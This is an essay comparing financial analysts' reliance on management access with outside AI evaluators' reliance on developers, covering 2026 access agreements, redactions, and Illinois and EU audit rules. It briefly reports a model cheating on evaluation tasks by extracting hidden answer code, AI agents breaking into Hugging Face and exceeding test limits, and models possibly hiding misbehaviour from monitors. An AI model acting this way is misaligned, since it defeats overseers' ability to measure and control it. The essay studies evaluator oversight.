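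Private conversations can also help someone make sense of facts they already have. Suppose Tan has learned from Larkfield's distributors that a new pump is selling quickly, but doubts that Larkfield can make enough of them. On a factory visit, the head of production mentions that the new pump uses the same assembly line as an old model. This detail means little to most investors, but it gives Tan good reason to raise the earnings forecast. Larkfield may lawfully share an immaterial fact even if it completes an analyst's mosaic of information. Reyes, whom Larkfield no longer invites, could call the same distributors and still not know whether the factory can keep up.

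Solomon and Soltes's results fit this account. Only hedge funds, not pension funds or investment advisers, traded better after meetings. If managers had been revealing a takeover or the next quarter's earnings, almost anyone in the room could have profited. An ambiguous remark is more useful to someone who has done a lot of research or asks better questions. Managers also told Solomon and Soltes that they were cautious about what they disclosed and had the company's chief lawyer attend the meetings.

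Managers may also reveal information through their behaviour. Solomon and Soltes cite research in which emotion in chief executives' voices on earnings calls helped predict which companies would later have to restate their accounts. They wonder whether a chief executive can speak to an investor privately without revealing anything. To learn what investors try to find out, Park and Soltes (2017) placed a research associate with investor relations experience inside two companies, where the associate recorded more than 1,200 questions from private meetings. According to Becht and colleagues, this evidence suggests that investors use the meetings to assess managers and to supplement public information.

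Solomon and Soltes conclude that private meetings undermine Regulation FD's aim of equal access, even when everyone obeys the rule. A regulator could forbid the meetings, but that would make it harder for managers to explain a complicated business and for investors to judge the people running it.

### Does AI make connections less valuable?

*Friends and Machines* (Du, Xu and Zhang, 2025) found that after the release of ChatGPT, analysts who had attended the same school as one of a company's executives became more accurate relative to those who had not. The study covered forecasts made immediately after companies announced their results, when analysts have a lot to read and little time. One might have expected AI to help analysts without connections catch up, since it can summarise a company's filings and transcripts in seconds.

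Du and colleagues' most useful check was to look at unexpected ChatGPT outages, during which the advantage disappeared. An outage doesn't change whom an analyst knows, so the disappearance makes it more likely that AI was responsible. The effect was also stronger among analysts who were more likely to use AI. Du and colleagues suggest that AI helps connected analysts make better use of their conversations with executives. It may also save them time when several of their companies report at once.

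The result is a little surprising, because an earlier study found that school ties stopped improving analysts' recommendations in the US after Regulation FD. Ties may help more with quarterly forecasts than with recommendations, or they may have become more useful since then. Sharing a school is also only an indirect sign that an analyst talks to an executive. Still, it is plausible that when every analyst can process public information quickly, private conversations account for more of the remaining differences between analysts, and a company that refuses to talk to an analyst does that analyst more harm.

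### Publishing a list of private meetings

The Shenzhen Stock Exchange in China requires companies to disclose their private meetings. It proposed fair-disclosure guidelines similar to Regulation FD in 2006, and in 2007 it began requiring companies on its main board to list private meetings in their regular reports, which might not appear until months after a meeting. In July 2012 the exchange shortened the deadline to two trading days for all its listed companies. A company must now post the date, place, attendees and topics of each meeting on a public website.

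In *Public Disclosure of Private Meetings*, Ru, Zheng and Zou (2025) found that when analysts could see that a competitor had just visited a company, they became less likely to visit it themselves. Those who stayed away were also more likely to stop covering the company. The researchers argue that the first visitor has an advantage, so other analysts do better to look elsewhere. Before the change, analysts often had no quick way of knowing about such visits. According to the researchers' 2022 draft of the paper, only 19% of visits were followed within a month by an earnings forecast from the visiting analyst.

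Compared with the years before the rule, investors had worse information about a visited company immediately after the visit, but not over the longer term. Unvisited companies in the same industry gained attention, and information about them improved in the short run. The rule therefore seems to have spread analysts more evenly across companies. Under the rule, however, a company that welcomes a friendly analyst first might discourage more sceptical ones from visiting.

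*Disclosed Analyst Corporate Site Visits*, another study of the rule, reports more positive effects. It uses a comparison with the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which did not impose such a strict requirement. After the rule took effect, auditors made larger corrections to the accounts of Shenzhen companies that had hosted visits, and financial statements and analysts' forecasts improved.

Managers in China can still use private meetings to influence forecasts. Hu and Li (2025), in *Expectation management through private interactions*, studied meetings at companies whose managers had strong reasons to want forecasts they could beat. Analysts who attended lowered their forecasts more than analysts who did not. Hu and Li found that analysts cooperated partly to get better access to managers' information and partly to win underwriting business for their employers. Researchers suspected the same exchange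 in the US in the 1990s, but they could not tell who had attended the meetings.

A public list of visitors could also show whether companies punish critics. Anyone could compare the names with the analysts' ratings and see whether Reyes's visits to Larkfield stopped after the downgrade. A gap would not prove retaliation, since Reyes might have stopped asking to visit. To rule that out, the company would also have to publish the requests it refused.

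## Are outside evaluators of AI models in the same position as analysts?

Outside evaluators depend on AI developers even more than analysts depend on companies, and the evaluators' readers have fewer ways to notice a mistake. The pressure to please developers may be weaker, because a developer gains little from praise that nobody believes and because evaluators do not depend on income from share trading or investment banking. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept working with the nonprofit evaluator METR after it had criticised them. But these are a few cases over a few months, and there appears to be no systematic study of whether evaluators soften their reports.

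Research on analysts suggests that dependence on access does the most harm when the company has something the assessor needs, can withdraw it at will, and prefers favourable reports, and when readers cannot easily tell that a report is wrong. Lim's model, for example, holds only if managers have useful information and give more of it to optimistic analysts.

### What only the developer can provide

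Evaluators test a developer's models or safety practices and report on them. They might measure how well a model writes software, or check whether it deceives its users. Anyone can do some of this once a model is public, but a developer can offer evaluators much more information. For a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and an account of incidents inside OpenAI.

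Tests of a finished model can come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that only the developer's own staff use. Other risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

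*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One of the most useful facts METR learned from this access was the date on which each model became available to most employees. Outsiders see only the public launches, so they cannot tell how far ahead the internal models are.

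If Larkfield Pumps' management won't talk to an analyst, the analyst can still read the company's accounts, listen to its public earnings calls and talk to its distributors. An outside evaluator who is refused access by an AI developer can test the released models but has much less information about the unreleased ones.

### The 2026 access agreements

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

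OpenAI followed on November 16 with pilot agreements for four organisations: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, and lets OpenAI ask an assessor to delay publication.

Two of the four, Transluce and Apollo, have described their terms in some detail. Transluce lists its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares these terms with METR's position at Anthropic and an ordinary analyst's position.

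| | Analyst covering a US company | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the conclusions | The analyst | METR | Apollo | Transluce |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Nothing, though it may check facts in parts of a draft | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
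| How long it lasts | No fixed term | Ongoing, according to Anthropic | Four months | Six weeks |

The second row shows the largest difference. Larkfield can refuse to talk to Reyes, but it cannot cross out paragraphs of Reyes's report the way a developer can with an evaluator's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe which evidence it could not discuss, but it told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

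Redaction of this kind can make a harsh verdict less convincing by removing the reasons for it, though it cannot make the verdict milder. Apollo's agreement creates a similar problem with interviews, because Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

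These terms are still better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR didn't change any conclusions or soften any wording because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

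### Ending or narrowing access

Developers can also end these arrangements or let them lapse. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is correct, whereas a bank supervisor does not need the bank's goodwill. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check, because an evaluator that can publish an unwelcome finding has some influence even if it can't give the developer orders.

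Public promises make it more awkward for developers to cut off evaluators. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as part of its commitments under the accord. A developer that dropped all its evaluators would publicly break that pledge, but replacing a troublesome evaluator with a more lenient one might not break it.

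A developer can also keep working with an evaluator but give it less access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

The timing of the Transluce pilot could also create some pressure. The six-week pilot began in early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the broader assessment, much as an analyst writes about a company while wanting a meeting with its management next quarter.

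### Do developers prefer favourable reports?

Developers have reason to want a favorable report, since customers, investors and regulators may read it, but they also want people to believe it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside experts partly to build trust in its evaluations and safeguards. A report can build that trust only if readers think the evaluator was free to write a critical one. Managers who regularly took critics' questions on earnings calls seem to have gained credibility for the same reason.

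It is also harder than in finance to tell which findings a developer would dislike. Most of the METR team concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Many people found this alarming, but it supported Amodei's argument in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. It also made Anthropic look very productive. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's tolerance of this finding is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an evaluator it strongly disagreed with.

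Two other findings from the same work were less favorable to Anthropic. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

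METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had shown it both the public wording and the private estimate, which let it compare the two. An evaluator who gives up access in order to speak freely may therefore have less to say.

### Can readers tell when an evaluator is wrong?

When Larkfield reports its earnings, everyone can see that one analyst missed by a cent and another by 19 cents. Evaluators of AI models seldom face a test like that. If an evaluator judges that a model carries a low risk of catastrophe and no catastrophe follows, that doesn't show the judgement was right, because a model with a much higher risk might also have caused none.

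Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Even measuring a model's ability can involve a lot of judgement. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its standard method; 71 hours when it discarded those attempts; and more than 270 hours when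 it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. An evaluator who wanted to reassure readers could have published only the lowest figure, which came from the standard method, without breaking any rule.

METR then had to reach an overall view by other means. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, relying partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed some of the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to hide it. The argument is reasonable, but gratitude for access could slightly bias this kind of judgement, and readers would have no way of measuring the bias.

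In the 1990s, analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares gave it flattering ratings but not flattering earnings forecasts, probably because forecasts were easier to check. If evaluators of AI models respond to pressure in the same way, it will affect their test scores less than their overall verdicts, such as whether a risk is "low" or a safeguard "adequate".

Comparing evaluators will not reveal much either. Researchers could rank analysts because many of them forecast the same number for the same company, but the four organisations at OpenAI mostly study different things. METR is to examine bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Apollo is to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good. If one of them is too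 generous, there may be no other report on the same question to compare with its findings.

### How evaluators' incentives differ from analysts'

Being few in number can also protect evaluators. Larkfield could ignore one of its six analysts without many people noticing. When OpenAI offered its four assessors less than it had promised, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the complaints within two days. Prestige seems to protect well-known analysts in a similar way when they downgrade a company. A small or new evaluator cannot count on this protection.

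Money affects evaluators less directly than it affects analysts, because evaluators have no trading commissions to lose. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR announced new funding in 2026 for work that includes risk assessments, studies of monitoring systems and investigations of AI incidents.

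Rules about payment address a conflict like the one investment banking created for analysts, but they do not remove an evaluator's need for access. Donors may also be more willing to fund a nonprofit evaluator that has access to the leading laboratories, which would still give the evaluator a financial reason to stay on good terms with them.

Goodfire is an odd fit in this group because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such work may be very useful, but it deserves less weight than an outside evaluation.

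Personal ties are another possible source of bias. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Such ties could make evaluators reluctant to embarrass their friends, but they may also help evaluators get information, as shared schooling once helped analysts.

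### What happened after evaluators criticised a developer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that METR did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR (2026) published two reviews in May, one of the version it first received and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended that readers use the first and explained how the two differed.

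Anthropic did not visibly retaliate. Three months later it gave METR extensive private data for the study of research speed, and in October it gave METR staff access similar to that of employees. This is the clearest case of a developer giving a critic more access, although Anthropic may simply have needed a respected evaluator to keep its September promise. It is too early to know how Anthropic will respond to the criticisms METR published in November.

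OpenAI's record is more mixed. In October METR reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). Less than four weeks later OpenAI announced plans for two more assessments with METR. One would test the monitoring system again, though the two had reached only a preliminary agreement on it. OpenAI would probably not have planned a repeat test if it had wanted to punish METR for its criticism.

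But OpenAI gave its assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, when he too spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

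METR's criticism might have made OpenAI more cautious, but nothing public shows that it did. The limits also apply to other assessors, so they don't look like a punishment of METR. OpenAI may have worried about leaks, or found its original promise hard to keep.

In early October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving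 outside auditors much less access.

The November agreements show that OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but they don't show whether it gave auditors less access because of the dispute. Public statements also conflict about why Korbak lost his job. The case still shows how an evaluator could lose information without losing its agreement. Much of what METR learns comes from employees who are willing to explain things. If employees start to think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they may answer only the questions they have to. The evaluator would still have its desk and laptop, but it might not know what employees had stopped telling it.

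The absence of open retaliation in these cases also cannot show that evaluators feel free to criticise. Matsumoto raised the same problem with analysts' downgrades. An evaluator might leave a harsh sentence out of a draft before the developer sees it, and its continued access would then look like proof that the developer tolerates criticism.

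## Would a rule like Regulation FD protect AI evaluators' candour?

A rule like Regulation FD probably would not protect AI evaluators' candour. Regulation FD limits what a company may tell favoured outsiders, but evaluators mainly worry that a developer will stop telling them things. The rule would also barely affect the 2026 access agreements, because it lets a company share secrets with anyone who agrees to keep them. Access that a developer cannot withdraw over a finding would protect evaluators more, especially if the public could see which requests the developer refused and what it cut from reports. EU rules now come close to guaranteeing such access, but they give the experts who receive it no right to publish. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 but lets each developer choose its own auditor.

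To compare the options, suppose an AI developer called Brackwater has given Hollin, a small nonprofit evaluator, a year's access to its internal systems, ending on June 30. On May 31, Hollin reports that Brackwater's monitoring software misses everything the company's AI agents do on one group of servers, so agents could misbehave there without anyone noticing. Hollin wants to renew its access, but Brackwater is free to refuse.

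### Publishing more for everyone

Regulation FD took away much of the advantage that well-connected analysts had. Large companies began to tell the public more, but many small ones lost analyst coverage. A similar rule for AI would make a developer publish whatever it showed an evaluator, provided the rule left out Regulation FD's exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential. Evaluators would then have less to lose by offending the developer, and outsiders could check their work.

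Cotra makes a good case for moving in this direction. She argues that safety standards cannot develop while people have to rely on opaque judgement, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to prove wrong. Developers could probably publish more than they do, such as fuller results from standard tests and accounts of past incidents. Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

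But a developer cannot publish an unreleased model or a full record of its security measures. Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The first reason is a good one, since nobody can take back a published security weakness. The second is more self-interested, but it also matters for safety. Competitors would be among the first to read a published training method, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should not want them to have it.

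If Brackwater had to publish everything it showed Hollin, it would not show Hollin its server logs. Attackers would learn from those logs where nobody was watching, and future AI models might learn the same from the published text. Hollin would then probably never find the flaw. Critics of Regulation FD feared a similar chilling effect, but the effect would do more damage here because Hollin has no other way to learn about Brackwater's internal monitoring.

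### Private access in return for public findings

Regulation FD once let companies share confidential information with credit-rating agencies that published their ratings, but this exemption did nothing to stop a company from favouring a generous agency. AI evaluators already work on similar terms. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR published its conclusions in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving the public an assessment that nobody could have made from released models alone.

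The main drawback is that each new evaluator is another place secrets can leak from. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two attacks on METR's systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of publicly available models, and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information. But it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer that reads this could reasonably hesitate to give a small nonprofit information about its most capable models.

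Evaluators can also cause harm by testing badly. Some tests of hacking ability lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside testers had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a test. It blamed a combination of the test set-up, the controls and the models' growing abilities. Developers make similar mistakes. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. Still, the incidents the outside testers found support developers' view that they should not have to admit every evaluator who applies.

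The findings also depend on evaluators' skill. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A second evaluator could rerun such tests and show whether the first had been too generous or too harsh.

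As this arrangement requires, Hollin publishes its finding that Brackwater's monitoring has a serious gap. Brackwater reasonably removes the details of which servers the gap affects, but then lets the agreement lapse, which it is free to do. If a second evaluator had the same access, Brackwater would gain less by dropping Hollin, because the other evaluator would probably find the same gap. But Brackwater would then have to trust two organisations with its secrets.

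### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

In an earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (March 2024) asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research by people who test AI models without an agreement. At the time, leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models, and a company could close a researcher's account without explanation. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem".

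Researchers also described pressures similar to those on sell-side analysts. They had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped an applicant get into its access programmes. Some researchers might study milder problems to avoid trouble with a company. These observations came from informal discussions among Longpre, colleagues and others in the field, so they do not measure how common these pressures were. They also leave out anyone who had already decided testing was too risky, just as data on downgrades leave out analysts who were too worried to issue one.

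The proposal had two parts. In the legal part, developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed set rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and usually keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. In the technical part, they would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts, backed by an open appeals process. Developers would also promise not to limit research merely because it went against their interests. Most importantly, a company would no longer be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic kept at the time.

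Longpre and colleagues also suggested that universities or nonprofits could decide who gets access, as the University of Michigan had done for research on data from Meta's social media users. They acknowledged that this would fail if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded the more critical ones.

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and adopted part of the idea before publication, extending its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The 2026 agreements give a few chosen organisations far more access than a safe harbour would, but they don't help researchers whom no developer has chosen.

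With a safe harbour, Hollin could keep testing Brackwater's public models after June 30 without fear of losing its account, but it could not check whether Brackwater had fixed the monitoring, which its readers would most want to know.

### Agreements that outlast a bad report

Regulation FD never stopped companies from shutting out critics, and the rule that protects analysts from retaliation binds only the analysts' own employers. An AI developer could give evaluators more protection by agreeing in a contract to end their access only for stated reasons, such as a security breach or a serious testing error, and to let a neutral party settle disputes.

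A fixed term alone is not much help. Hollin already has one, and the problem is that it ends a month after its report. Brackwater could instead decide on renewal before Hollin starts writing, so the report could not affect the decision. Or it could give Hollin one long term with no renewal, so Hollin would have nothing to gain from a friendly report near the end. But Hollin would then have to leave when its staff knew Brackwater's systems best, and a new evaluator would need months to catch up.

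A ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce, though it sounds simpler. Brackwater could say that its budget had changed or that it wanted an evaluator with different skills, and Hollin would have to prove that the real reason was the report. A list of permitted reasons avoids this problem by making Brackwater justify its decision. Developers could fairly object that such a list might force them to keep an evaluator who is careful with secrets but not very good at testing. Minimum standards of competence would partly answer this objection, but there is still little agreement on how to evaluate an AI model well.

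The developer also has to be willing to make all these promises. Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. A better contract would only partly solve that problem, because Anthropic could still decline to sign the next one.

### What Illinois and the EU require

Legislators can take that choice away from developers. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Advocates had also pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither state kept the requirement in its law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate serious risks, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page.

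The table compares the provisions that matter most for an evaluator's candour. They come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the EU evaluations work.

| | Illinois audits | EU evaluations by outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer, every year | The Commission |
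| Who pays | The developer, but it may not tie payment to the result | No stated rule, but probably the Commission |
| Who can dismiss | No stated limit on the developer | The Commission, which has three listed grounds |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents | Whatever suits the evaluation, which can include all the access that employees have, and more |
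| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted copy of the report | No right for the experts to publish |

The Illinois audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot pay extra for a clean report. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still hires an auditor every year, and an auditor who finds serious failings in 2028 may not get the work in 2029. The auditor therefore needs access to the developer, as an analyst needs access to management, and also wants its future business, the same incentive that inflated analysts' ratings at investment banks.

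The auditor also checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass even if its models were dangerous. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the premises. Such limits make sense for material a foreign government might want to steal, but they make it harder to write a detailed criticism.

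A developer that skips the audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so public embarrassment would probably hurt more.

The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's bill would not clearly help an evaluator's sources either. It bans retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or certain colleagues. It does not cover reports to outside auditors. An employee who volunteers information to an auditor may have less protection than one who goes to the Attorney General, although other whistleblower laws still apply. Employees may well notice this difference after the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI.

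The EU rules go much further in separating evaluators from developers. The Commission can appoint experts after a public call, from a standing list, or directly from the AI Act's scientific panel. Before choosing an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object that an expert does not meet the criteria, but the Commission decides. The listed grounds for dismissal are serious doubt about the expert's independence, failure to protect confidential information, and clear proof from the developer that the expert was never suitable; they do not include an unwelcome finding.

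The EU rules also make it harder for a developer to narrow an expert's access without ending it. The Commission can demand source code, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and access to the computers that run the model, all by a set deadline. The developer may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators look at, which makes it harder to prepare answers in advance.

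But experts may come to depend on the Commission instead, since it decides whether to appoint them again. This pressure is probably weaker, because the Commission has no product to sell, though it could still have political reasons to prefer a quiet or a dramatic result. The Commission has to consider earlier appointments when it judges an expert's independence, which may limit the problem.

Secrecy is a bigger drawback. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential and have no right under the regulation to publish their findings, whereas METR can at least tell the public its main conclusions about Anthropic. An expert working for the Commission may be able to speak more freely, but perhaps only to the Commission.

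Both laws also need evaluators who are skilled and independent, and there may not be many. According to MultiState, auditors have about a year and a half to build the expertise that Illinois will need. Most of the people who best understand developers' internal systems have recently worked with those developers, and under the EU rules, recent contracts could count against them. An organisation like METR might one day have to choose between working with a developer by agreement and evaluating that developer for the Commission.

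Compulsion could also make developers' staff less helpful. A company that resents an inspection can hand over every document on time and volunteer nothing.

If Hollin were Brackwater's auditor in Illinois, Brackwater would have to publish a redacted copy of Hollin's report within 30 days of receiving it, but could then hire a different auditor for the next year. If the Commission had appointed Hollin instead, Brackwater could not respond to the report by ending Hollin's access, and the Commission could demand evidence that Brackwater had repaired the monitoring. But customers might not learn about the gap unless the Commission chose to tell them.

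### A public record of refusals and redactions

Shenzhen's rule on private meetings shows that companies can publish a list of their visitors within days of a meeting, though readers cannot detect retaliation from it unless it also includes the visits companies refused. For AI, a public record could list who asked a developer for access, what the developer granted or refused, and what it removed from the final report.

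METR already publishes part of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November review of its risk report, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. The *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the four companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such statements are useful even when the evidence has to stay secret, because readers then know how much to take on trust.

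Illinois will require a weaker form of this. A developer that redacts an audit report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must also publish how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. The law does not require developers to list the evaluators they turned away. Transluce's promise to report what OpenAI declines covers only one evaluator for six weeks.

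A full record would also cause problems. Even a short description of a redaction can reveal sensitive information, and a list of evaluators with access shows hackers where secrets are kept. Evaluators a developer rejected for poor security or weak expertise might not want that made public. Delaying publication and giving reasons only in broad categories would reduce these problems, but a developer could use a category as broad as "security" to hide a refusal made for other reasons.

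Publication could also change which developers evaluators approach. In Shenzhen, analysts became less likely to visit a company after they saw that a competitor had just been there. If evaluators reacted the same way, they might usefully spread their work across more developers. But they might also avoid a developer that already had one evaluator, even if that evaluator was unusually lenient.

Under such a rule, Brackwater could still refuse to renew Hollin's access, but the record would show that it did so within weeks of a critical report. That timing would not prove retaliation. The pattern would be more suspicious if Brackwater had kept several evaluators who wrote milder reports and dropped two who were critical, but that would still be only a handful of cases, whereas finance researchers could study thousands of recommendations. Brackwater would also have to give a public reason for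 its decision, and a journalist or customer could ask who was now checking the servers.
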